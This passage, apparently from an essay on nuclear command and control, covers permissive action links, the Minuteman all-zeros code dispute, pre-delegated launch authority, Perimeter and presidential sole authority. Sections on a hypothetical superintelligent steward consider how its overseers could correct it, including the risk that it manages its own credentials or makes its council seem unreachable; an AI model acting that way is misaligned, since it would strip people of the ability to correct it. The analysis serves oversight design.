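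According to Bellovin, they changed their minds because locks gave them more freedom over where to keep weapons. In a crisis, commanders want to move weapons out of a few large depots that an enemy could destroy. But dispersed weapons are easier to capture, and lower-ranking officers control them. *The secret code is 00000000*, which Bellovin posted to a cryptography mailing list in 2004, describes this problem in West Germany. NATO planned to meet a Soviet armoured attack with short-range nuclear weapons close to the border, where the attackers might overrun them within hours. An officer about to lose his position might also fire one without permission. Locks let NATO keep weapons near the front because neither the officer nor the Soviet army could use them without the code.

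The argument is persuasive because it identifies something the armed services wanted and received in return for giving up control. Lemnitzer's testimony is direct evidence that they resisted, but the explanation of why their resistance faded was reconstructed later.

The Navy had less to gain from PALs. Its weapons were at sea, far from foreign soldiers and invading armies, and submerged submarines were hard to reach by radio. Navy weapons therefore went without PALs in normal service. According to the Columbia University survey, the Navy activated locks only when it brought certain weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, ashore. Kennedy's 1962 decision nominally included weapons for naval aircraft on carriers in European waters, but the committee never accepted the case for locking weapons on American ships. Submarines relied on crew procedures until the captain's safe was introduced in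 1997.

### A slow timetable

The programme had just begun when the Cuban missile crisis broke out in October 1962. Some weapons in Europe already had PALs, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. This was better than relying on a sentry with a carbine, but it still depended on an American acting in time.

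In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority. Wiesner had expected the full programme to finish in August 1964, but progress remained slow, and in July of that year the Department of Defense (1964) sent the White House a schedule with requirements that ran through 1966. The smallest weapons were especially hard to fit with locks. The available locks were too heavy for the Davy Crockett, a light nuclear weapon that infantry could fire from a recoilless gun.

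In 1974, during the Greek–Turkish crisis over Cyprus, the US secretary of defense learned that many battlefield weapons still had no PALs. According to the Columbia University survey, deployment was complete in 1976, but about half the US nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical locks in 1981. Both can be true if the 1976 date counts mechanical combination locks as PALs, as some sources do.

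Those mechanical locks were supposed to be temporary. Wiesner had proposed them for weapons that engineers could not easily refit, including Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles and eight-inch artillery shells, until better hardware was ready. The Energy Department was created in 1977, and its summary still lists both missiles with five-digit tumbler locks, so some weapons kept the temporary locks for at least fourteen years. A mechanical lock would delay a thief, but it lacked the electronic protection that disabled later weapons when someone tampered with them.

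### Britain without codes

Britain had no coded locks on its air force's nuclear bombs, the last of which it retired in 1998. *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, Jones's account of his BBC investigation, reported that crews armed the bombs by turning a bicycle-lock key. The British military had resisted proposals from civilian officials to fit PALs. The security writer Bruce Schneier, quoting the BBC in *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* (2007), noted that the bomb itself needed neither a code nor a second key and that most of the security was procedural.

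The BBC also reported that British submarine commanders could in theory launch without a coded message from the prime minister's office. The Ministry of Defence said it was satisfied with its safeguards, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007). The US president's code only identifies him, so AFP was wrong to say, in contrasting the two countries, that the US head of government must supply a PAL code.

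The British case fits the history of the American lock. Britain did not put its bombs on another country's aircraft, so it had no need to control an ally's pilots. Instead, it trusted its own servicemen for decades. No wrongful launch resulted, but none resulted from American weapons without locks either, so this record cannot show how much a lock reduces the risk.

### The 00000000 dispute

The most famous story about nuclear codes comes from Blair, who served in US launch centres in the early 1970s. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he described a conversation with Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson. McNamara said he had personally seen to it that Minuteman missiles had PALs. Blair told him that Strategic Air Command had set the locks to eight zeros and that every crew knew the combination. McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked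 and outraged."

Blair wrote that the launch checklist told crews to confirm that nobody had dialled any other digit into the panel. He said Strategic Air Command worried less about an unauthorised launch than that the locks might block an authorised one.

The story of the all-zeros code spread widely in 2013 in articles such as Gizmodo's *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos Was* (2013), which said the code was set almost as soon as McNamara left office and gave the number of missiles as 50. The Minuteman force entered service in 1962 and the Air Force changed the system in 1977, so the zeros cannot have lasted more than about fifteen years. The force grew to 1,000 missiles, and 50 is the size of a single squadron.

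When Congress asked the Pentagon for an explanation, the Air Force replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force also said that the launch centres did not store the codes.

Blair answered in 2015 with the Air Force's own documents. A technical manual from June 1973 shows the enable panel with its eight code switches at zero and gives 00000000 as the setting "under normal conditions". To enable the missiles, a crew member turned a separate switch 45 degrees. The launch checklist included that step but none for entering a code. Blair said that he and thousands of other former crew members could confirm that the zeros stayed in place during the firing sequence.

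Unlike the earlier manual, one from March 1978 has a checklist step for inserting an unlock code, and its normal panel setting is no longer a row of zeros. Blair said this was the first mention of unlock codes in the series of manuals going back to 1962. The two manuals cover different models, the Minuteman II and the Minuteman III, so the contrast could be due to the missile rather than the year.

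The official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977 shows that the launch centres held the launch enable code until the Air Force removed it that year. According to its account of Rivet Save, the programme that let one launch officer sleep on duty, the command first had to end each centre's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code".

In 2004 Blair pointed out that the locks came into use in the same year that he and Garry Brewer published an article on the terrorist threat to nuclear weapons. Bellovin took the article to be the cause, but Blair's later account and the official history point to money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, which meant the remaining officers would be on alert more often and would need sleep. The article may have helped, but the timing can be explained from the documents without it.

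Bellovin objected to Blair calling the Minuteman device a PAL, because the device controlled the missile and a PAL is part of the warhead. He argued that PALs were meant for weapons that someone might capture and had "nothing to do with our own launch officers". He was therefore not surprised that the Air Force had used zeros, although he thought Blair was right to call for a real code.

Bellovin was right about the device but too sweeping about its purpose. Wiesner had listed unauthorised use by American forces as one thing a lock could prevent, and the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that officials considered locks for these missiles. In August 1963 they postponed the decision until they had a feasibility report. The document also casts some doubt on McNamara's memory, because the first Minutemen had been on alert since the previous year.

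The Air Force's denial may be true in a narrow sense. According to the manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the panel that sent the enable command. The zeros may therefore have been a setting that released a code already in the equipment, rather than the code itself. Even so, the crew needed nothing from outside the launch centre. According to Blair, the Air Force's statement that the codes were not in the centres was true only after 1977, and its reply to Congress left this out.

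The documents show that for years Minuteman crews could enable their missiles without a code from higher command, but not who chose the zeros or whether Strategic Air Command was defying a civilian order. The only evidence on those questions is Blair's account and McNamara's surprise.

HuffPost pointed out that the two-officer launch procedure still applied when the codes were set to zeros, and so did the squadron's voting. But the zeros removed the only barrier that would have worked against officers willing to conspire, since every other safeguard depended on people inside the force.

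### Who sets the code

A lock restrains only people who do not have the code. The PAL in an allied aircraft's bomb worked because the Americans had the code and the pilot did not. The Minuteman panel did not restrain Strategic Air Command's crews, because the command chose the setting and printed it in their checklists. A longer code printed in the same checklists would not have restrained them either.

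Codes that the rules assign to the right people can also be passed to others in a crisis. Wiesner wrote that an officer in the field could be given the combination if circumstances required it. Cotter, who had managed such arrangements, described a choice between two risks. If too many people have the codes, control is lost, and if too few places hold them, an enemy can destroy them all. One partial solution is to keep the codes close to the weapons in encrypted form, so that people on the base cannot read them until a key arrives from elsewhere. According to the Columbia University survey, some Air Force bases appear to do this.

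The same test would apply to a lock on changes to a superintelligent steward. Suppose a company ran the steward and a public body had the right to correct it. If the company generated the credentials and could replace them, the public body's authority would last only as long as the company chose to respect it. If the steward managed its own credentials, it would be like a launch crew that sets its own code. Proposals to put locks on AI chips raise the same question of who controls the credentials, however strong the cryptography.

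Anyone who relies on a lock also has to check that it is on. McNamara was in charge of the missiles for much of the 1960s and still believed, some forty years later, that they had been locked. A panel in every launch centre would have shown him that they were not, and the setting was printed in an unclassified manual.

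## Why was launch authority delegated in advance?

If an attack killed everyone entitled to send the code for a locked weapon, the weapon would stay unusable. Strategists use "decapitation" to mean an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts their links to the armed forces. In the United States, where only the president may order nuclear use, one bomb on Washington could in principle have left the whole arsenal unusable. A Soviet leader who believed this would have had a reason to strike Washington first in a serious crisis.

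Pre-delegation gives an enemy less reason to kill the president, because some commanders could still retaliate afterward. Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* compares it with two alternatives. Presidential succession passes the whole office down a legal list, from the vice president to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet. That could take too long in a nuclear attack, and few of these people would be ready to manage a nuclear war. Under devolution, only military command would pass, first to the secretary of defense and then to the highest-ranking officers. Feaver and Geers doubt that civilian leaders would accept this or that the courts would allow it. It could also produce several acting commanders-in-chief if communications with some officials were restored and then failed again.

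Pre-delegation leaves legal authority with the president, who sets the terms and can take back control once contact returns. It also costs almost nothing, while a communications network that could survive any attack would be extremely expensive, if engineers could build one at all.

### Assertive and delegative control

Feaver distinguishes two ways of controlling an arsenal, assertive and delegative. Under assertive control, the centre keeps tight control of the weapons, and they stay unused if its orders stop coming. Under delegative control, the people who have the weapons can use them without further orders from the centre. Narang describes assertive systems as failing safe when the centre stops sending orders, and delegative systems as failing deadly.

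He thinks a state's position between the two can change between peacetime and the stages of a war. The United States during the Cold War and the British submarine force gave crews the ability to launch even in peacetime. Pakistan probably controls its weapons tightly in peacetime but would give battlefield units that ability early in a war, because India might cut their communications. China seems to wait until very late, perhaps until after it has absorbed a nuclear strike. Much of this is inferred from each state's strategy, since governments hide their command arrangements.

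Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that handing over launch authority early makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side has formally crossed the other's red line.

### What Eisenhower approved

Advance authority was first given for air defence, where there was the least time to consult the president. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended nuclear warheads as the main armament against Soviet bombers. A nuclear blast was large enough to make up for poor aim, and the panel thought that small warheads exploding at high altitude would do little harm on the ground. It also wanted the military to have advance authority for the "instant use" of these warheads. Eisenhower signed such an authorisation in April 1956, according to the National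 Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). Detailed procedures followed in December, weeks before the first nuclear air-defence rocket, the Genie, entered service.

Authority to respond to other kinds of attack took longer to delegate. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarises a joint State and Defense Department draft from February 1957 that would have covered a hostile attack almost anywhere. The draft excluded minor attacks and attacks on minor US forces, limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets, and required them to report any use to the president immediately. Eisenhower approved a final version on 22 May 1957, but it only set guidelines, and officials then spent more than two years turning them into instructions for individual commanders.

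Eisenhower supervised the wording of the instructions himself. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes a June 1958 meeting at which he said that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that speed might require more delegation. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that the instructions would leak and that allies would restrict US weapons or try to expel US forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

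That December he returned to the question of who else commanders could pass the authority to. He did not want lower commanders, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, to receive it without his specific approval. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, asking him to brief the commanders so that they would all understand the instructions the same way.

Accounts date the approval to early or late 1959, probably because Eisenhower approved a general text early in the year and kept revising it. The last revision is from May 1960. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) names the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command as recipients of the individual versions. Others received the authority too, and Feaver and Geers put the number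 at up to seven generals and admirals between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

The commanders could act only when there was no time for the president or his lawful stand-in to decide, and only in "circumstances of grave necessity". The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964) describes these cases most clearly. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote it for President Lyndon Johnson, whose rules were essentially those of 1959. The table combines Bundy's summary with the National Security Archive's explanation of it.

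| Situation | Did the commander have to try to reach the president? | What he could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from the air or space | No | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | No | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Strategic attack on the continental United States | Yes, by every effort that would not endanger his command | Soviet territory, on the order of the head of Strategic Air Command |
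| Attack on major US forces abroad | Yes, by every effort that would not endanger his command | The attacking forces, but not Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack |

The first two rows reflect Eisenhower's view that using nuclear weapons against military targets far from civilians was "a very much less serious matter". The limit in the last row was meant to stop a clash over Berlin from automatically becoming an all-out war. It would have worked only if Soviet leaders had also been willing to keep a nuclear war limited, and their public statements suggested that they were not.

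The instructions for forces abroad did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks. Burr points out that the US commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if Soviet-bloc armies had overwhelmed his forces in West Germany in a conventional attack. But this authority lapsed as soon as he could communicate with the president or a lawful stand-in.

### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

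According to Burr (2025), John F. Kennedy learned of the arrangement before he took office, when a White House aide showed him a booklet on it. Ten days after the inauguration, Bundy warned him that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Kennedy still left the instructions in place, and they were in force during the Berlin and Cuban missile crises.

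During the Cuban missile crisis, the Joint Chiefs of Staff narrowed the oldest part of the delegated authority, which covered the use of nuclear weapons in air defence. General John Gerhart, who commanded North American air defence, asked whether he could still use them against bombers from Cuba. He warned that most of his Nike-Hercules missile units had no conventional warheads. The Joint Chiefs told him to use only conventional weapons around Florida unless events elsewhere indicated a wider attack. The next day, a general in their war room asked his staff whether Gerhart was right about the warheads, and he mostly was. Officials were trying to limit a response without knowing how heavily the plans they had approved relied on nuclear weapons.

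The Cuban missile crisis may also have turned Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, against pre-delegation. The Air Force had test-fired an intercontinental missile at the height of the crisis. In January 1963 McNamara told colleagues that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. In March 1964 he nevertheless recommended updated pre-delegation instructions, and President Johnson approved them.

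In October 1968 Johnson's advisers reviewed a plan named Furtherance, which in some circumstances provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had been killed or could not be found. Feaver and Geers report that the advisers wanted the response to depend on which country had attacked, and to be non-nuclear if the attack was conventional. Their advice suggests that the careful distinctions of 1959 had not been applied in every war plan.

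The later record is limited. The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the authority in 1976, but the National Security Archive cites work by Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, indicating that the delegation continued until at least the late 1980s. In 1998 the White House declined to comment, but *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, in the Los Angeles Times, cited other sources who said some elements still existed.

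### Forty years of partial secrecy

Part of the secret came out almost at once. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, the commander of continental air defence, told *U.S. News and World Report* that he did not have to ask Washington before firing a nuclear rocket at a hostile aircraft. The Pentagon had approved the interview. The *New York Times* repeated the story a year later, embarrassing the Defense Department, which tightened its rules on public comment.

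The broader instructions stayed hidden much longer. When Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, raised the subject in the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the denial. A historian mentioned the instructions in print in 1983, and the first documents became public in 1998. The instructions themselves became public in 2001 with passages still blacked out, apparently because those passages related to current war plans.

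Secrecy undermined one purpose of delegation, because the threat of retaliation by commanders cannot deter an enemy from trying to kill the president if the enemy does not know about it. Feaver and Geers think that disclosing some of the policy helps deterrence, but disclosing too much shows an enemy how to defeat it. They add that presidents are supposed to publish their delegations of authority in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, but never did so for nuclear weapons.

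### Sealed letters in British submarines

Britain deals with the same danger by having the leader decide in advance. Each new prime minister handwrites four identical "letters of last resort", one for the commander of each missile submarine, and the crew keeps the letter in a safe on board. A commander may open the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British state and that neither the prime minister nor the chosen nuclear deputy can give an order.

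Much of the public account comes from the historian Peter Hennessy, who interviewed former officials and ministers. He has reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The choices usually described are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use the commander's own judgment, or to place the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so no outsider has been able to verify their contents.

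The commander already has the physical ability to launch, and the letter gives him the authority. The letter is narrower than Eisenhower's instructions because it takes effect if the state is destroyed, rather than if contact is lost during an attack, and because the commander carries out a decision the prime minister has already made, unless the letter leaves the choice to him. The disadvantage is that the prime minister decides, often in the first days in office, without knowing who will attack, why, or what will be left to protect.

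### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet engineers took a more technical approach with Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. It entered service in the mid-1980s. Its central components were command rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight, they would broadcast launch orders to nuclear missiles across the country, including those whose usual chain of command no longer existed.

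The fullest descriptions come from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet command systems, and David Hoffman, an American journalist who interviewed him and other insiders. In their account, the leadership had to activate the system during a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions, and the equipment checked whether links to the leadership still worked. If the sensors detected explosions and the links had failed, the power to launch the command rockets passed to a small crew of officers in a deep bunker.

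Perimeter therefore automated the detection of an attack and the sending of orders to the missiles, but people still decided whether to switch it on and launched the command rockets. It is much less clear whether the crew were really free to refuse or were only following a procedure once the conditions were met. Feaver and Geers mention the Dead Hand, as Perimeter is also known, as an example of automatic retaliation, but that description fits the sensors better than the crew.

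The evidence about the Soviet Perimeter system is weaker than the evidence about the American instructions. It comes largely from the memories of retired insiders, who disagree about how automatic the system was, and nothing comparable to Eisenhower's revised drafts has become public. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but he did not make clear how the current version works.

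Yarynich argued that the Soviet Perimeter system made war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. The same argument applies to any kind of advance authority, and it may be the best argument for delegating, because a leader who can wait is under less pressure to fire on a false alarm. It holds even if the enemy doesn't know about the arrangement, as long as the leader trusts it.

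### Can the centre be lost?

The argument for pre-delegation depends first on the chance that the leader will be out of reach when needed. Two shootings suggest this could happen even without an enemy attack. When a gunman shot Reagan in 1981, the aide carrying the briefcase of nuclear plans was left behind at the hotel while the president went to hospital. When Kennedy was assassinated in 1963, Pentagon officials worried about where the officer with the briefcase was. According to Burr, the new president, Johnson, had sent back the briefcase offered to him as vice president and had to be briefed on the flight to Washington.

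Those gaps show that the centre can fail, but they don't show that generals should have launch authority, because civilian successors could be better prepared instead. Jimmy Carter assigned a briefcase of nuclear plans to his vice president, Walter Mondale, and later administrations have done the same. This narrows the gaps without letting any officer act alone, though a large attack on Washington could still kill both the president and the vice president.

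### Can a subordinate recognise the conditions?

The conditions for using delegated authority have to be ones that a commander under attack can judge correctly, and the record on this is less reassuring. Eisenhower insisted that a commander should know "in fact" that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred. But the instructions in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the Atlantic commander only to identify the available means of contact in advance and try them all. If he established that communication was impossible, he could "assume" that an attack had occurred.

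Silence from Washington is weak evidence of an attack unless the communication links are very reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that an attack would always cut a commander's link to Washington, and that ordinary faults cut it on 1 day in 100. Faults would then cut the link about a thousand times as often as attacks, so a commander who heard nothing should put the chance of an attack at about 0.1%.

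If he had to try three links that failed independently, ordinary faults would silence all three on only 1 day in a million. Silence would then be due to an attack about 91% of the time. But if a shared cause, such as a solar storm, silenced all three on 1 day in 10,000, the figure would fall to about 9%. Requiring him to try every link was therefore sensible, but how much it helped depended on how different the links were.

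Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. None of the instructions described above allowed him to strike first. A commander with his outlook might sincerely have believed the conditions were met when the president would have disagreed.

### Does the authority stay where it was put?

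Eisenhower relied on a few commanders keeping the instructions to themselves. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the Pentagon, wrote in his 2017 memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, that this failed in the Pacific, where the commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had passed his authority on to subordinates. Radio links between Hawaii and the western Pacific often failed for part of the day, so Felt had the same reason to delegate as the president did.

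Ellsberg had made related claims decades earlier. In *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, a 1977 newspaper report, he described a major at Kunsan in South Korea who had twelve aircraft in 1960, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. The major felt he could order them to attack targets in Russia and China. Ellsberg also said he had seen an authorisation for the Pacific commander, handwritten by Eisenhower.

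This is one man's testimony, and the major's belief does not prove that anyone had given him the authority. But such bombs did not yet have coded locks in 1960, so he could have acted on a mistaken belief.

Hardware cannot fully prevent unauthorised use either. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander with advance authority must have everything needed to issue a valid order without help from above. He can therefore make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. A lock that opened only with a code sent from Washington would prevent this, but it would defeat the purpose of the delegation.

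As far as anyone knows, no American commander misused the delegated authority. That is some evidence of discipline, but none of them faced the full conditions for using it, since no president was out of reach during a nuclear attack.

### Naming deputies for an AI override

Suppose a society had entrusted its protection to a superintelligent steward and given a small council the right to correct or dissolve the steward. The council's enemies, or a faction that didn't want the steward changed, could gain by killing or isolating the council's members. Naming deputies in advance would reduce the incentive to do this, but only if everyone knew that deputies existed. Their existence and the general conditions under which they would take over should therefore be public, even if their locations are secret.

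How much power the deputies should have is a harder question. Feaver and Geers have tried to apply pre-delegation to cyber conflict, which also involves speed, surprise and decisions that few leaders understand. They conclude that advance authority makes most sense for defence, because it is often hard to identify an attacker and the damage can often be reversed. Applied to a steward, their reasoning suggests letting deputies take limited, reversible steps, such as suspending some of its powers. Deputies would need stronger proof that the first holders were gone before rewriting its goals or dissolving it. Suspending its powers might still harm people who depended on the steward, so even this comparison with air defence is imperfect.

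Deputies would also need several independent signs that the council was out of reach before they took over. At least one of those signs should not pass through systems that the steward runs. Otherwise a single fault, or the steward itself, could make the council seem out of reach when it was not.

The nuclear instructions handled the capture of a president badly. They were written for a president who was dead or cut off, and they ended the commander's authority when contact returned. If the same rule applied to an AI override, a council member seized by a faction could still answer the telephone, and the call would cancel the deputies' authority just when it was needed. The override rules would need a way to establish that council members were acting freely, such as a meeting in person or confirmation by people outside the faction's reach.

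The Pacific case suggests barring deputies from appointing their own deputies. Otherwise, the people who could alter the steward might soon outnumber those chosen by law. A ban would help but might not be enough, since Eisenhower also opposed further delegation, and Ellsberg still found the major when he visited a base and asked him. An inspector would need to ask engineers and operators what they believed they could do, as well as read the official list.

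An automatic deputy, perhaps another AI that acted when the council stopped responding, would remove the risk that a human deputy acts out of fear or ambition. It would also bind a future society to conditions that someone wrote earlier and might have got wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the dangers of advanced AI agents, and its possible remedies include limiting agents' power to commit and involving humans. On Yarynich's account, Perimeter's designers also left the last step to people. For an AI override, a human deputy who could judge the circumstances and decline to act would guard against a badly written condition better than any sensor.

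## Who can refuse a president's order to launch?

Eisenhower's instructions dealt with a president who could not give an order, but not with one who gave a terrible order. US rules require a second person to repair a warhead or turn a launch key, but the president can decide on nuclear war alone. In a footnote to his 2018 article, Blair wrote that the two-person rule bars control by any single person "other than the president".

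### Why one person decides

The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the armed forces. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his explicit permission, and a 1948 policy paper formalized the rule. In *NC3 Decision Making*, an essay on nuclear command, control and communications, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2019) describes the original idea as a civilian check on the military's use of the bomb. It assumed that presidents would be more cautious than the military, which he thinks was probably true at least through the 1960s, when presidents several times held back more warlike military advisers.

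Ballistic missiles added a second reason. In Jacobson's *Q&A* (2018), an interview for Princeton's alumni magazine, Blair explained that the launch procedure dates from the early 1960s, when an attack could arrive in 30 minutes, or 15 from a submarine. Planners wanted to be able to respond before the missiles destroyed the command system, and they assumed sane leadership.

The president's authority to order a launch has a thinner legal basis than most people suppose. Wellerstein points out that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 authorizes the president only to transfer weapons from civilian to military custody. The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief but gives Congress the power to declare war, and it does not settle which power covers a nuclear strike.

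Many people also wrongly believe that the secretary of defense must confirm a launch. Under US law, the chain of command normally runs from the president through the secretary to the commanders, but the president can direct otherwise. William Perry, a former secretary, has confirmed that the role is advisory and that a determined president could bypass it.

### What the codes prove

The president's card and the crews' sealed codes can verify where an order came from, but not the reasons for it, its legality or the president's state of mind. A delusional president would read out the same characters as one responding to a real attack. Credentials for correcting an AI could likewise show which official had sent a correction, but not whether the official should have sent it.

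Anyone who wanted to object would have to do so during the emergency conference call, but might not be on it. Blair wrote that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none joined, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. Once the president has decided, the war room normally sends the order straight to the launch crews. Strategic Command receives it at the same moment and could try to cancel it, but Blair thought the cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late.

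### Three attempts at a check

In 1973, while training for missile duty, Air Force Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and maintained that launch officers did not need to know whether an order was lawful. It discharged him in 1975 after a board found his leadership inadequate.

Hering had not disobeyed any order. Still, the Air Force had a real argument that launch officers should not judge the president's reasons. If they did, an enemy could doubt that the missiles would be launched, and junior officers would be making national policy. Wellerstein expects most people to agree that launch officers should not make that judgment, and he then asks who should. The Air Force's answer to Hering would have been stronger if someone higher up had been responsible for asking his question.

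In August 1974, as the Watergate scandal ended Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the Pentagon to check with them before carrying out any strange orders from Nixon, according to press reports and later recollections. Schlesinger's place in the normal chain of command gave him some claim to authority but no veto over the president, and Kissinger was not in that chain. Blair thought the intervention may have been prudent but called it legally dubious, unreliable and a bad precedent.

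General Milley's case came closest to a military veto. On 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi phoned him about her fears over President Trump and nuclear weapons. *Peril*, by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, reports that Milley then gathered officers from the war room, told them he had to be involved in any launch, and had each confirm that they understood. In September, Milley told the Senate that he had reviewed the existing procedure with them and had not tried to insert himself into the chain of command.

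The two accounts describe nearly the same meeting, but they differ on whether Milley reminded officers to include him in the conference or told them to wait for his agreement. Reminding them would enforce a procedure that already includes the chairman as an adviser, while requiring his agreement would take a power that belongs to an elected civilian. On Milley's account, the meeting was a legitimate but weak safeguard, because a president who left him out could still have given a valid order.

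Schlesinger and Milley may each have made a reckless launch less likely. But the officers in the war room would have had to decide within minutes whether to obey a president with the right code or a superior who had no power to veto the order. Wellerstein considers such an informal check perhaps the worst arrangement, because it adds uncertainty to a crisis for all but the most obviously mad orders. He argues that if people rely on a veto, the state should specify who has it.

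General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and General John Hyten, then its head, both said in November 2017 that officers would refuse an illegal order. They spoke around the time of the first congressional hearing in more than four decades on the president's authority to launch. Blair was unconvinced. The crews would probably have the order before the generals could intervene, and an order can be disastrous without being illegal. Military lawyers have also approved the prepared war plans for certain circumstances, so an officer who refused to carry one out would have to argue that those circumstances did not apply. Kehler and Hyten did not clearly explain when that would be the case.

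### Warning time and false alarms

The procedure allows little time for any of this. According to Blair, warning crews have three minutes from the first satellite and radar reports to make a preliminary assessment, and land-based missiles can launch less than five minutes after the president's order. If a submarine missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, that leaves about seven minutes to assemble the conference, brief the president and reach a decision. Blair estimated that in some situations the president would have six minutes or less to decide, after a briefing as short as 30 seconds.

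He called this pressure "jamming" the president. Officially, US forces can absorb an attack and then retaliate. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said that in practice the military had "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead landed.

Warnings can be false, as three well-known cases show. On 9 November 1979 a training scenario got into the live warning system at the North American air defence headquarters, and screens there and in Washington showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board. Officers found the mistake within minutes because the satellites and radars had detected no attack.

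On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar made the displays show two incoming missiles and then hundreds. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that there was no attack. The fault recurred three days later.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told Blair that a call woke him one night with a report of 220 Soviet missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. He was preparing to phone Carter when a third call reported the error. Blair dated the calls to 1979 and blamed a defective chip. But the chip failed in 1980, and the 1979 alarm came in mid-morning Washington time, so the calls probably happened in June 1980.

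The third case was Soviet. On 26 September 1983 a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted the new system and reasoned that a real attack would not begin with five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could not have launched anything, but his report would have shaped what Soviet leaders believed.

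Blair wrote that no Cold War false alarm reached an American president, but that more recently presidents had been told several times of an ambiguous threat in progress because of missile tests in Asia and the Middle East. Strategic Command now tries to start the conference earlier, sometimes before a missile has left the ground, which gives the president more time to decide but with worse information.

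A second decision-maker would do little to prevent a launch based on a false alarm, because both people would see the same false warning and hear the same briefing. Giving the president more time to decide would help much more. A veto is better suited to stopping a president who wants to strike first without good cause, when there is usually no missile in flight and no deadline.

### What the reforms would change

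Most reform proposals leave retaliation to the president and restrict first use. The best-known bill is the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Edward Markey introduced alongside a House version from Representative Ted Lieu. It would bar the use of federal funds for a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised such a strike. Representative Scott Peters has a narrower bill, which his office summarises in *HR 3564 "Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025"*. Blair and Wellerstein describe the other main proposals in the table.

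| Proposal | Change to the present rule | What the president could still decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Stone, Federation of American Scientists, 1975 | A majority of a committee of senior members of Congress must agree to first use | Retaliation |
| Markey and Lieu | Congress must declare war and expressly authorise a first-use strike | Use after the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs confirm a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally |
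| Peters | The defense secretary must certify to congressional leaders that a first strike is valid and legal | Defence against nuclear attack on the United States or its allies |
| Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman | The defense secretary confirms that a first-use order came from the president, and the attorney general certifies that it is legal | Retaliation |
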